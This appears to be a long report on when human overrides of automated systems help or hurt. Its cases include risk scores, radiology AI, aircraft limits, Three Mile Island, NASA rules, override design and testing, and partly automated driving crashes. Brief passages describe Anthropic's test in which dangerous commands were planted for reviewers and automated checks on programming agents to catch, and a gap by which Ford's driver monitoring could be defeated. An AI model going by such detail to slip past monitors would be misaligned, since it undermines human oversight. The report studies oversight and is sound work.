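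Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

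The workers' overrides probably improved the results, but they were correcting miscalculated scores. The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database, so their overrides don't show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score. They also investigated most of the cases that the system had flagged by mistake, although many of the errors were small and some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

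De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the score existed. Newer workers may catch fewer faults, a problem Bainbridge feared in automated plants.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

Later trials measured what happened to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

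Children in the households with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse, since many abused children never see a doctor and many injured children were not abused.

The teams achieved this without following the score, seemingly by choosing better among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of those with high scores. The trial's nearest equivalent to an override was a decision not to investigate a child with the highest score, 20. After such decisions, the children later did almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the harm index if the teams had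 not seen the score, but only about 0.1 worse if they had. The difference is large but uncertain (p = 0.07).

A likely reason is that the score and the workers had different information. The score summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams that had the score wrote more in their notes about custody, other children in the family and recent changes. Nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty. The score may have let teams spend less time searching old records and more time on the current report.

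State law requires some investigations regardless of the score, so no group in the trial let the score decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in this rule's favor, that if it skipped children whom workers had investigated, those children would have been no worse off. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the workers, but much weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score.

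Fairness is a stronger reason to keep the workers. The rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own, without a matching reduction in harm compared with the teams that had the score.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. In Colorado, by contrast, the teams had not investigated more children with high scores. Both trials support giving experts a score and letting them disagree with it, but neither tests whether they should have disagreed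 less.

### Radiology

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have, each independently of the other. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

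That average combines two opposite effects, since the AI's help improved diagnoses when its predictions were confident and made diagnoses worse when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost gains to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and to correlation neglect, which led them to count the same evidence twice.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how double counting can do harm when the AI is unsure. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that makes pneumonia nine times as likely relative to no pneumonia. The odds are now even, and she puts the chance at 50%. The AI has picked up the same shadow and also predicts 50%. It has told her nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again:

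(1/9) × 9 × 9 = 9, or a 90% chance.

She has become nearly certain on the basis of two uncertain readings. Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error. If she multiplies by three instead of nine, she gets odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, which may still be enough to change the treatment.

When the AI is confident, double counting rarely changes the decision. If the AI predicts a 99% chance of disease and the radiologist has seen the same evidence, counting it twice raises her estimate from 99% to more than 99.9%, and she would treat the patient either way. If she has missed that evidence, the prediction can correct her even if she gives it too little weight.

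The study is a limited guide to overrides. It mainly compares radiologists with and without AI help, so the average result doesn't show whether they improved on the AI. And, as Grimon and Mills point out, results from medical trials that use historical cases may not carry over to other settings. A radiologist might take more care over a patient she is treating.

Research on medical guidelines addresses the same question, though no machine is involved. Angelova and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication.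 Doctors and their relatives may know when a guideline doesn't apply, or they may be overconfident.

### Hiring, stock and sales forecasts

Success is often simpler to measure in business than in courts or hospitals, but managers' overrides have a mixed record there too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in a 2018 study, cited by Angelova and colleagues, that hiring managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires. This suggests that the frequent overriders would have done better to override less, but it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. Managers who rarely override may have good reasons when they do.

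In a field experiment published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured how profits changed when merchants at a car parts retailer could override a computer's stocking decisions. Overrides reduced profits on average, but raised them for newer products with growing sales. A computer that relies on past sales has little data on such products, while a merchant may know why customers have started buying them. The experiment covered only one retailer, and overrides might help more at a company whose products change faster.

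Records of sales forecasts are unusually complete, because researchers can compare the computer's forecast, the expert's adjusted forecast and the actual sales for every product. When a judge detains a defendant, by contrast, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Robert Fildes and colleagues studied forecast adjustments at supply-chain companies and found that small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, while large downward ones made them more accurate.

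An adjustment reduces the error only if actual sales are closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Suppose the computer predicts sales of 100 and a manager raises this to 140. She improves the forecast only if sales exceed 120. If sales are 115, she was right that the computer's forecast was too low, but her adjustment increases the error from 15 to 25. A large adjustment can therefore make a forecast worse even when it is in the right direction, which makes the success of the large downward ones more impressive.

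The likely explanation is that managers make large changes when they have definite information, such as the loss of a major customer, and small ones when they merely feel that a forecast is wrong. Optimism could explain why downward changes did better than upward ones, since a manager who hopes for a good month may find reasons to expect one. The data can't fully separate the effects of information and optimism, because the managers chose which forecasts to change. The forecast can also affect sales. A company that makes only 100 units because it expects to sell 100 won't learn that it could have sold 140.

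### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of experiments that measured how people and AI performed separately and together. They used 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone works. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination was most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperformed the AI or that involved creating content.

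This comparison is demanding. If people alone are right 60% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the two together 70%, the combination counts as a failure, even though the people have improved by ten percentage points. Whether it is a failure in practice depends on the alternative. Keeping the doctor lowers accuracy by five points if the hospital could let the AI decide alone, but if the law requires a doctor to decide, giving her the AI raises accuracy by ten.

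The pattern also fits the break-even rule, which is harder to satisfy when the machine is stronger. But the experiments covered many ways of combining people with AI, not only overrides, and an average across such different tasks is weak evidence about any particular one.

All the experiments predate the paper's final version of October 2024, so they used weaker AI systems than today's, and people probably outperform AI on fewer tasks now. In Anthropic's more recent test of programming agents, the testers' refusals would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Including the testers would not have let extra dangerous commands through either, because a command had to pass both their review and the automated check.

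### Where overrides helped and where they hurt

Experts had some information that the machine lacked in nearly all these settings, so having it is not enough to make an override worthwhile.

| Setting | What the expert could add | Effect of overrides compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Details of the charges, housing, warnings from court staff | Worse for about 90% of judges, better for about 10% |
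| Allegheny hotline | The call and the correct records | Probably better when the score was miscalculated |
| Colorado child protection | The new allegation | Slightly better, but not significantly so |
| Hiring | A manager's own impression of the applicant | Worse for managers who overrode often |
| Car parts | Knowledge of new products | Better for growing products, worse overall |
| Sales forecasts | News about customers and markets | Better for large downward changes, worse for small ones |

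The importance of the missing information seems to matter more. A new report that someone has hurt a child may be the main reason to investigate, and the Colorado score left it out. A defendant's address adds much less to a score that already covers his age, record and charges, so a bail judge who gives it much weight will change many decisions for little reason.

The kind of mistake the machine makes also matters. The fault in Allegheny produced a conflict between the score and the family's records, which an attentive worker could notice. The bail algorithm was working normally. If it gives 100 defendants a 10% risk of misconduct each and ten of them miss their court dates, its estimate was right, and a judge could not have picked out those ten unless she knew something that distinguished them from the rest.

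How people made the decision may also have mattered. The Colorado teams discussed each family until they agreed, while the bail judges generally decided alone, from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. Discussion may have exposed weak reasons for rejecting a score. Grimon and Mills could not test this because every team in their trial worked the same way. They did find that fairness improved more on some measures when teams were bigger.

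Overrides can help or hurt within the same profession. Some bail judges beat the algorithm, but most of their colleagues in the same court did not. Merchants who improved the stocking of new car parts made it worse for established parts. A company that judged those merchants only by their average results would have ended the overrides that were making it money.

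## Designing an override and testing that it works

Some overrides help and others hurt, so for each one a designer has to decide who has the final say, how much the operator may change and how much effort a change should take, and then test the result.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits set by an aircraft's computers. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers that enforce hard limits in normal operation. A pilot who holds the stick fully to one side, for example, can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees but no further. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Its control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

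Hard limits are most useful when a pilot has to react at once. If a mountain appears ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the aircraft just short of a stall. With a soft limit, she has to judge by feel how far she can pull without stalling.

The usual argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over above the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. Its crew pulled out at about five times the force of gravity, roughly double what an Airbus would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft safely. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll that started the dive.

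Hard limits also depend on sensors. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure a Lufthansa A321's angle to the airflow froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers used the two matching readings, which wrongly indicated a stall, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off by holding the stick back. They later removed the limit and restored normal handling by switching off part of the equipment that supplied the bad data.

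A fault can also remove a limit when the crew needs it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the stall protection switched off, and one pilot held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. A designer who chooses a hard limit therefore has to give the crew a quick way to remove it and a clear sign of whether it is working.

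### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic safety system when they should have left it running. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape from one of the reactors. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later, but the operators soon cut them back because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill. They did not realise that the reactor was losing water. A light on the panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. About half of the reactor's core melted.

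The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This finding is a strong argument for restricting an override. An interlock, which blocks a command until certain conditions hold, could have kept the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point. American regulators later imposed a similar rule through operating procedures.

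A complete ban on manual overrides would go too far, because emergency pumps can start when nothing is wrong, and someone must then be able to stop them. The leak ended only when staff closed a backup valve by hand, more than two hours after it began. The operators had working controls and permission to use them, but they misunderstood what was happening. Restricting overrides makes most sense where the signal that triggers the machine is more reliable than the operator's understanding of the situation.

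### NASA's rule for crews

NASA's standard for spacecraft requires that a crew be able to override "higher level software control and automation", including an automatic decision to abort the mission, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Each programme's engineers and independent safety authorities decide in advance how to apply this rule, so the crew doesn't have to work it out in an emergency.

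The crew must also be able to fly the craft by hand. NASA allows an exception during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, when the safe path is so narrow that a pilot could only follow the computer's guidance. At other times, manual control means that the crew can choose any path the craft can fly, not just one from a menu offered by the guidance computer. They must also have the displays, instruments or windows they need to do this. NASA considers the most robust arrangement to be an independent control system that bypasses failed equipment.

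An override also creates new ways to make a mistake, so the standard requires the craft to survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when another part has failed. For example, according to Behavioral Scientist, the Mercury astronauts had asked for a hatch they could open from inside with explosive bolts. After Gus Grissom's splashdown in 1961, the hatch blew early, the capsule sank and he nearly drowned. He may have bumped the plunger after disabling its safety mechanism too soon, or the bolts may have fired by themselves. A cover over a control makes accidental activation less likely but also slows the operator down.

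### How much the operator may change

People who would reject a machine's answer may accept it if they can change it a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

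| Experiment | What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Change each by up to 10 points | 76% |
| First | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Change each by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Second | Change each by up to 5 points | 71% |
| Second | Change each by up to 2 points | 68% |

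The size of the permitted change made almost no difference, and people used only part of it on average. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 points moved it by an average of 5.0, and those who could move it by up to 2 points moved it by 1.3.

A third experiment compared limited and unlimited changes. Participants made one round of forecasts, saw how well they had done and chose a method for the next. In that second round, those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, about the same as those who used its forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to adjust the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5. Because people picked their own method, these groups may have differed in skill. But participants randomly offered limited changes also did better than those offered unlimited ones.

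*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 280 people who forecast bicycle rentals. When they could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not adjust them. Charts of how the model worked had no clear effect on whether people chose it. People who could adjust freely had an average error of 100 bikes, compared with 110 for those offered limited adjustments, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also biased toward free adjustment, because about a quarter of the people offered limited adjustments rejected the model and forecast without seeing its predictions, while everyone who could adjust freely saw them.

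A designer could also let users choose the model or its settings. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which having this choice increased users' satisfaction and reduced their later adjustments. People don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst.

### Is a tight limit honest?

An adjustment limited to two points can do little to correct a large error. Suppose the model predicts that a student ranked at the 70th percentile, but a teacher knows that he was ill during the test and expects the 30th. She can lower the forecast only to the 68th, so in this broken-leg case the override exists only in name.

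The same two points could decide whether a student with a forecast of 69 gets a scholarship that requires 70. A small adjustment can therefore be a real override in borderline cases. Reviewing such cases also seems to suit people. In a study by Faas and colleagues, some of the lecturers and other specialists who checked an AI system's marks found it more rewarding to make sure borderline answers got a fair mark than to check every answer.

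A tight limit can also permit the wrong changes. In the supply-chain companies that Fildes studied, a cap would have allowed the small changes that tended to hurt forecasts and blocked the large downward ones that helped. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

Limiting an override is honest if the organisation tells people what the limit is. The participants in these experiments knew the exact limit and had to type it out before they chose, so nobody deceived them. The office thermostat that shifts the temperature by only one degree is misleading, because its dial appears to offer much more control. A company would also mislead a regulator if it claimed its staff could correct the model's mistakes when they could move the output by only two points.

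A better design would show the limit, freely allow harmless small changes, and provide a slower route for large changes based on a specific fact.

### How much effort an override should take

On that slower route, the operator might have to state a reason. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators explain high-stakes decisions in their own words. This takes longer than picking from a menu, but it prevents the operator from just choosing the first item, as some doctors in Medina may have done. Written reasons also help an auditor find out which kinds of override work.

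The danger is that a form will discourage good overrides too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators want to make 100 overrides, of which 60 would be right and 40 wrong. A new form puts them off 25 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Override precision rises from 60% to

35 / 55 ≈ 64%,

so the form seems to be working. But the net gain in right decisions falls from 20 to 15. If both kinds of error cost the same, a form or any other hurdle helps only when it stops more wrong overrides than right ones.

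Requiring a second person's approval can catch an impulsive decision, but in Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The second person is more likely to help if she judges the case before hearing what the first person thinks. This takes time, so the measure is unsuitable for most emergencies.

Designers can also make overrides easy in one direction only. A factory might let any worker stop a machine but require a supervisor to restart it. This works well when one mistake is much worse than the other, as when a hospital decides whether to keep a patient with chest pain. But the designer has to know which direction is safer. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were protecting the plant when they cut back the cooling water. The drawbacks of caution can also add up, since a hospital that keeps every doubtful patient will run out of beds.

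### Thinking before accepting advice

Researchers have more direct evidence on cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

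| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing measures reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. The three measures did not differ significantly. People without an AI still did much better on these questions, so the measures removed only part of the harm caused by the AI's wrong answers.

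Overall accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by nearly 5. This implies that people with a forcing measure did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. That is a rough inference from averages, but it makes sense if people who think harder about advice reject some good advice along with the bad.

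The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

A later experiment used longer tasks, in which an AI system first proposes a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. A control group did neither.

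Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but users thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful. A designer who relies on users' preferences could therefore pick the weaker measure. Combining the two exercises may have been useless or even harmful. Neither experiment shows whether these measures still work after months of daily use, when people may answer the questions as automatically as they once clicked "approve".

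If an operator has only seconds to act, the override should work immediately. The organisation can ask for her reasons afterwards.

### Time to effect and unannounced drills

Time to effect is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes. NASA requires software teams to include analyses of it in their safety evidence, along with documentation of how the crew can override the system. A tester should compare the time to effect with how long the operator's whole response takes.

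An average response time can hide slow responses. Suppose a fault causes harm after 60 seconds, and operators take an average of 40 seconds to override the system in 20 drills. If they took more than 60 seconds in three of those drills, the override came too late 15% of the time.

Some drills have to be unannounced. An announced drill tests whether the operator can use the control, but it is a poor test of whether she would notice a fault on an ordinary night, because she already knows something is about to happen. Testers can run surprise drills in a simulator, or on the real machine when a wrong response would do no harm. They also need a clear signal for a real emergency, or an operator may dismiss the emergency as another drill.

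Even a perfect record in drills can give too much confidence. Suppose an override works in all 30 drills. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

An override that works in all 30 of its drills could still fail almost one time in ten, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, in this case 10%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 years at one drill a month.

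It therefore makes sense to test some parts of the override separately. A technician can press a stop button hundreds of times in an afternoon, so the scarce drills can be kept for testing the people. The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies. For example, thirty successes by the day shift are weak evidence that the night shift would succeed.

### Seeded errors

Where reviewers handle many decisions, an organisation can learn faster whether they catch errors by planting some. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of its programming agent were also planted errors.

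Planting known errors among the recommendations can show whether a low override rate reflects a good machine or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2%. One supervises an excellent machine, while the other supervises a poor one and pays little attention.

| | Excellent machine, attentive reviewer | Poor machine, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
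| Wrong recommendations, of 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides, all of them right | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Override precision | 100% | 100% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 180 |
| Seeded errors caught, of 50 | 50 | 5 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate. They also have the same precision, because precision doesn't count the errors a reviewer misses. Only the seeded errors show the difference between them. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how many seeded errors reviewers catch and how long they spend on each case, but don't report results from this.

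The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors there are. If the inattentive reviewer catches 10% of the seeded errors and also caught 20 real ones, there were probably about

20 / 0.10 = 200

real errors. This is imprecise, since 5 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%, which would mean roughly 90 to 600 real errors. But even 90 is far more than 20.

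The estimate works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the reviewer will look better than she is. Too many seeded errors would also make her more alert than usual, so it is better to spread them over several months. The organisation should tell reviewers that it plants errors, without saying when, and must remove each one before anyone acts on it.

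A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error planted in the test. The test should therefore also include recommendations that look odd but are known to be right, to measure how often she overrides them.

### Checking overrides against later outcomes

Seeded cases show what reviewers can detect, but an auditor has to follow up on the overridden cases to find out whether real overrides improved results. She should check every override if she can, and a random sample of the recommendations reviewers accepted, since these may contain errors they missed. Whoever judges the outcomes should not know which cases were overridden.

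Small numbers are a problem here as well. If 12 of 20 overrides were right, the measured precision is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the overrides helped. With 120 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is above the 50% needed for overrides to help when both kinds of error are equally serious. If reviewers override 2% of recommendations, a department would have to process 10,000 recommendations to collect 200 overrides. It may have to combine results from several reviewers or years, and should restart the count if the machine changes substantially.

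### A checklist

An override needs to pass all five of these checks.

| Condition | How to check it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The control acts on the machine | Use it in every mode, at full load and with the main power off | It works only in some modes, or too slowly to prevent the harm |
| The operator has permission | Read the last 20 overrides and find out what happened to the people who made them | Operators paid a price for being right, or nobody has ever overridden the machine |
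| The operator notices the need | Run unannounced drills and plant a few errors | She catches planted errors only when she expects a test |
| The operator has the time and skill | Time the newest person who works alone, during a busy shift | Her slowest responses take longer than the time to effect |
| The operator's judgment is better in that case | Compare overrides with later outcomes, separately for each direction and type of reason | Precision is below the break-even point, or nobody knows what it is |

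## Partly automated driving as a worked case

As the operator of a partly automated car, the driver supervises a machine that steers and controls speed, and she has to override it when it goes wrong. Pilots train for this kind of work in simulators, but most drivers learn it on the road. In 2025, more than two million Ford cars and trucks had all or part of BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

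### Levels 2 and 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals her to. From Level 4 up, the car has to reach safety without her help.

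A hands-free system can still be Level 2. BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The driver's controls work differently at Level 2 and Level 3.

| Driver's action | BlueCruise (Level 2) | Level 3 under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
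| Steers | The car follows, and the system stays on while the car remains in its lane | Overrides the car once the force passes a threshold, so that a nudge doesn't count |
| Brakes | Cancels the automatic speed control | Overrides the car if she brakes harder than it does |
| Accelerates | The car speeds up and keeps steering, but above 80 mph she must hold the wheel | May override the car's speed control, within limits |

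At Level 3, the car may also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

The accelerator is the easiest of these controls to misunderstand. At Level 2, pressing it usually suspends automatic speed control but leaves automatic steering on. A driver who rests her foot on the pedal may therefore take over the braking without meaning to. The first officer of China Airlines 140 similarly took over only part of the control when he moved the elevator and left the stabiliser to the autopilot.

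Cars usually meet the first two of the five conditions for a useful override. The brake and the steering wheel act on the machine, and the driver needs nobody's permission to use them. The other three conditions, attention, time and judgment, are harder to meet.

### How long a takeover takes

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they were reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds. At that speed a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7.

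*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

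These averages probably understate how long the driver of a Level 2 car needs to take over. Most of the studies time the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals, which she can take before she understands what is happening ahead. In most of them the car also signals her to take over. A Level 2 car may give no such signal, because it may not have detected the danger.

### The San Antonio crash

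On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking heavily, died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why the car didn't react. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignored any vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required high confidence in a hazard from the radar and camera combined. Ford told investigators it would not expect the system to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night at highway speed.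 The driver was therefore the only real protection against this hazard. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph rule.

The driver was on a straight, lit road and had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver ahead of him had steered around it. But he told police he was following directions to a charging station, and the car's eye-tracking camera recorded where he looked.

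| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

A simple calculation illustrates how late this was. Suppose he had recognised the danger as soon as he looked up, taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car was travelling at 33.4 m/s. If he had reacted to what he saw 3.6 seconds before impact, he would have had 33.4 × 2.1 ≈ 70 metres left for braking, and would have hit the Honda at

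√(33.4² − 2 × 7 × 70) ≈ 11.6 m/s,

or about 26 mph. If he had reacted only at the next glance, 1.6 seconds before impact, he would have had about 3 metres left and hit it at about 73 mph.

To stop in time, he had to begin reacting

1.5 + 33.4 / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.9 seconds

before impact, so even the first of these glances came about 0.3 seconds too late. Braking then would still have made a great difference, because a car at 26 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 74.7.

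The result depends heavily on the reaction time. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which people who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. With that reaction time, the driver would have hit the Honda at about 43 mph. He might also have needed longer than 0.4 seconds to see that the Honda wasn't moving. In a laboratory study where hazards were rare, people who saw only brief clips of a road missed 57% of sudden hazards. The calculation covers only braking, though, and he might have avoided the Honda by changing lanes, as the driver ahead had done.

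### The Xiaomi crash

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 got a warning before a crash that killed three students in Anhui, China, in March 2025. According to the log that Xiaomi published, the car was travelling at 116 km/h at night with its assistance system on, and roadworks had closed its side of the expressway. The car detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow. About one second later, the driver took over, turned the wheel and pressed the brake about a third of the way. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

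Under the same assumptions as the San Antonio calculation, a driver at 116 km/h must begin reacting 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. This driver may have had only half that time, and reacted faster than the average participant in takeover studies. The override worked and the driver used it promptly, but it existed almost in name only because the chance to use it came so late.

Some minutes earlier, the car had warned the driver about distraction and about holding the wheel, so the driver may not have been paying full attention. Someone who had been watching the road might have braked before the final warning or pressed the pedal harder after it. The log comes from Xiaomi, the manufacturer, which had an interest in how people understood the crash. But even on its account, the warning was useful only to a driver who was already nearly ready to act.

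### What the driver monitoring missed

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes. In the cars the NTSB investigated, the system gave an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for one second in total, and the system classed him as attentive.

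A driver could defeat this system without trying. If she looked away for 4.9 seconds, glanced up for 0.2 and then looked away again, she would never get an alert, although she was looking away for

4.9 / 5.1 ≈ 96%

of the time. At 74.7 mph, the car would travel about 164 metres between glances.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must alert drivers when they look away for three seconds, or for shorter spells that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count, so none of the San Antonio driver's last three glances would have reset it.

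The second BlueCruise crash exposed another gap, in the system's ability to tell where a driver is looking. In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing two people. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, but the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. When investigators put a volunteer in the same position and asked him to look at a phone, the system consistently classed him as looking at the road.

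Speeding also left her less time to act. The NTSB calculated that the stopped cars were visible for about 5 seconds at 71 mph and would have been visible for 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. With a 1.5-second reaction and the same braking as before, a driver needs about 3.8 seconds at 71 mph and 2.9 at 45. Keeping to the limit would have raised her margin from a little over one second to five. Ford offered a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the limit, but BlueCruise didn't require it, and a driver could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

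### Overreliance and what Ford knew

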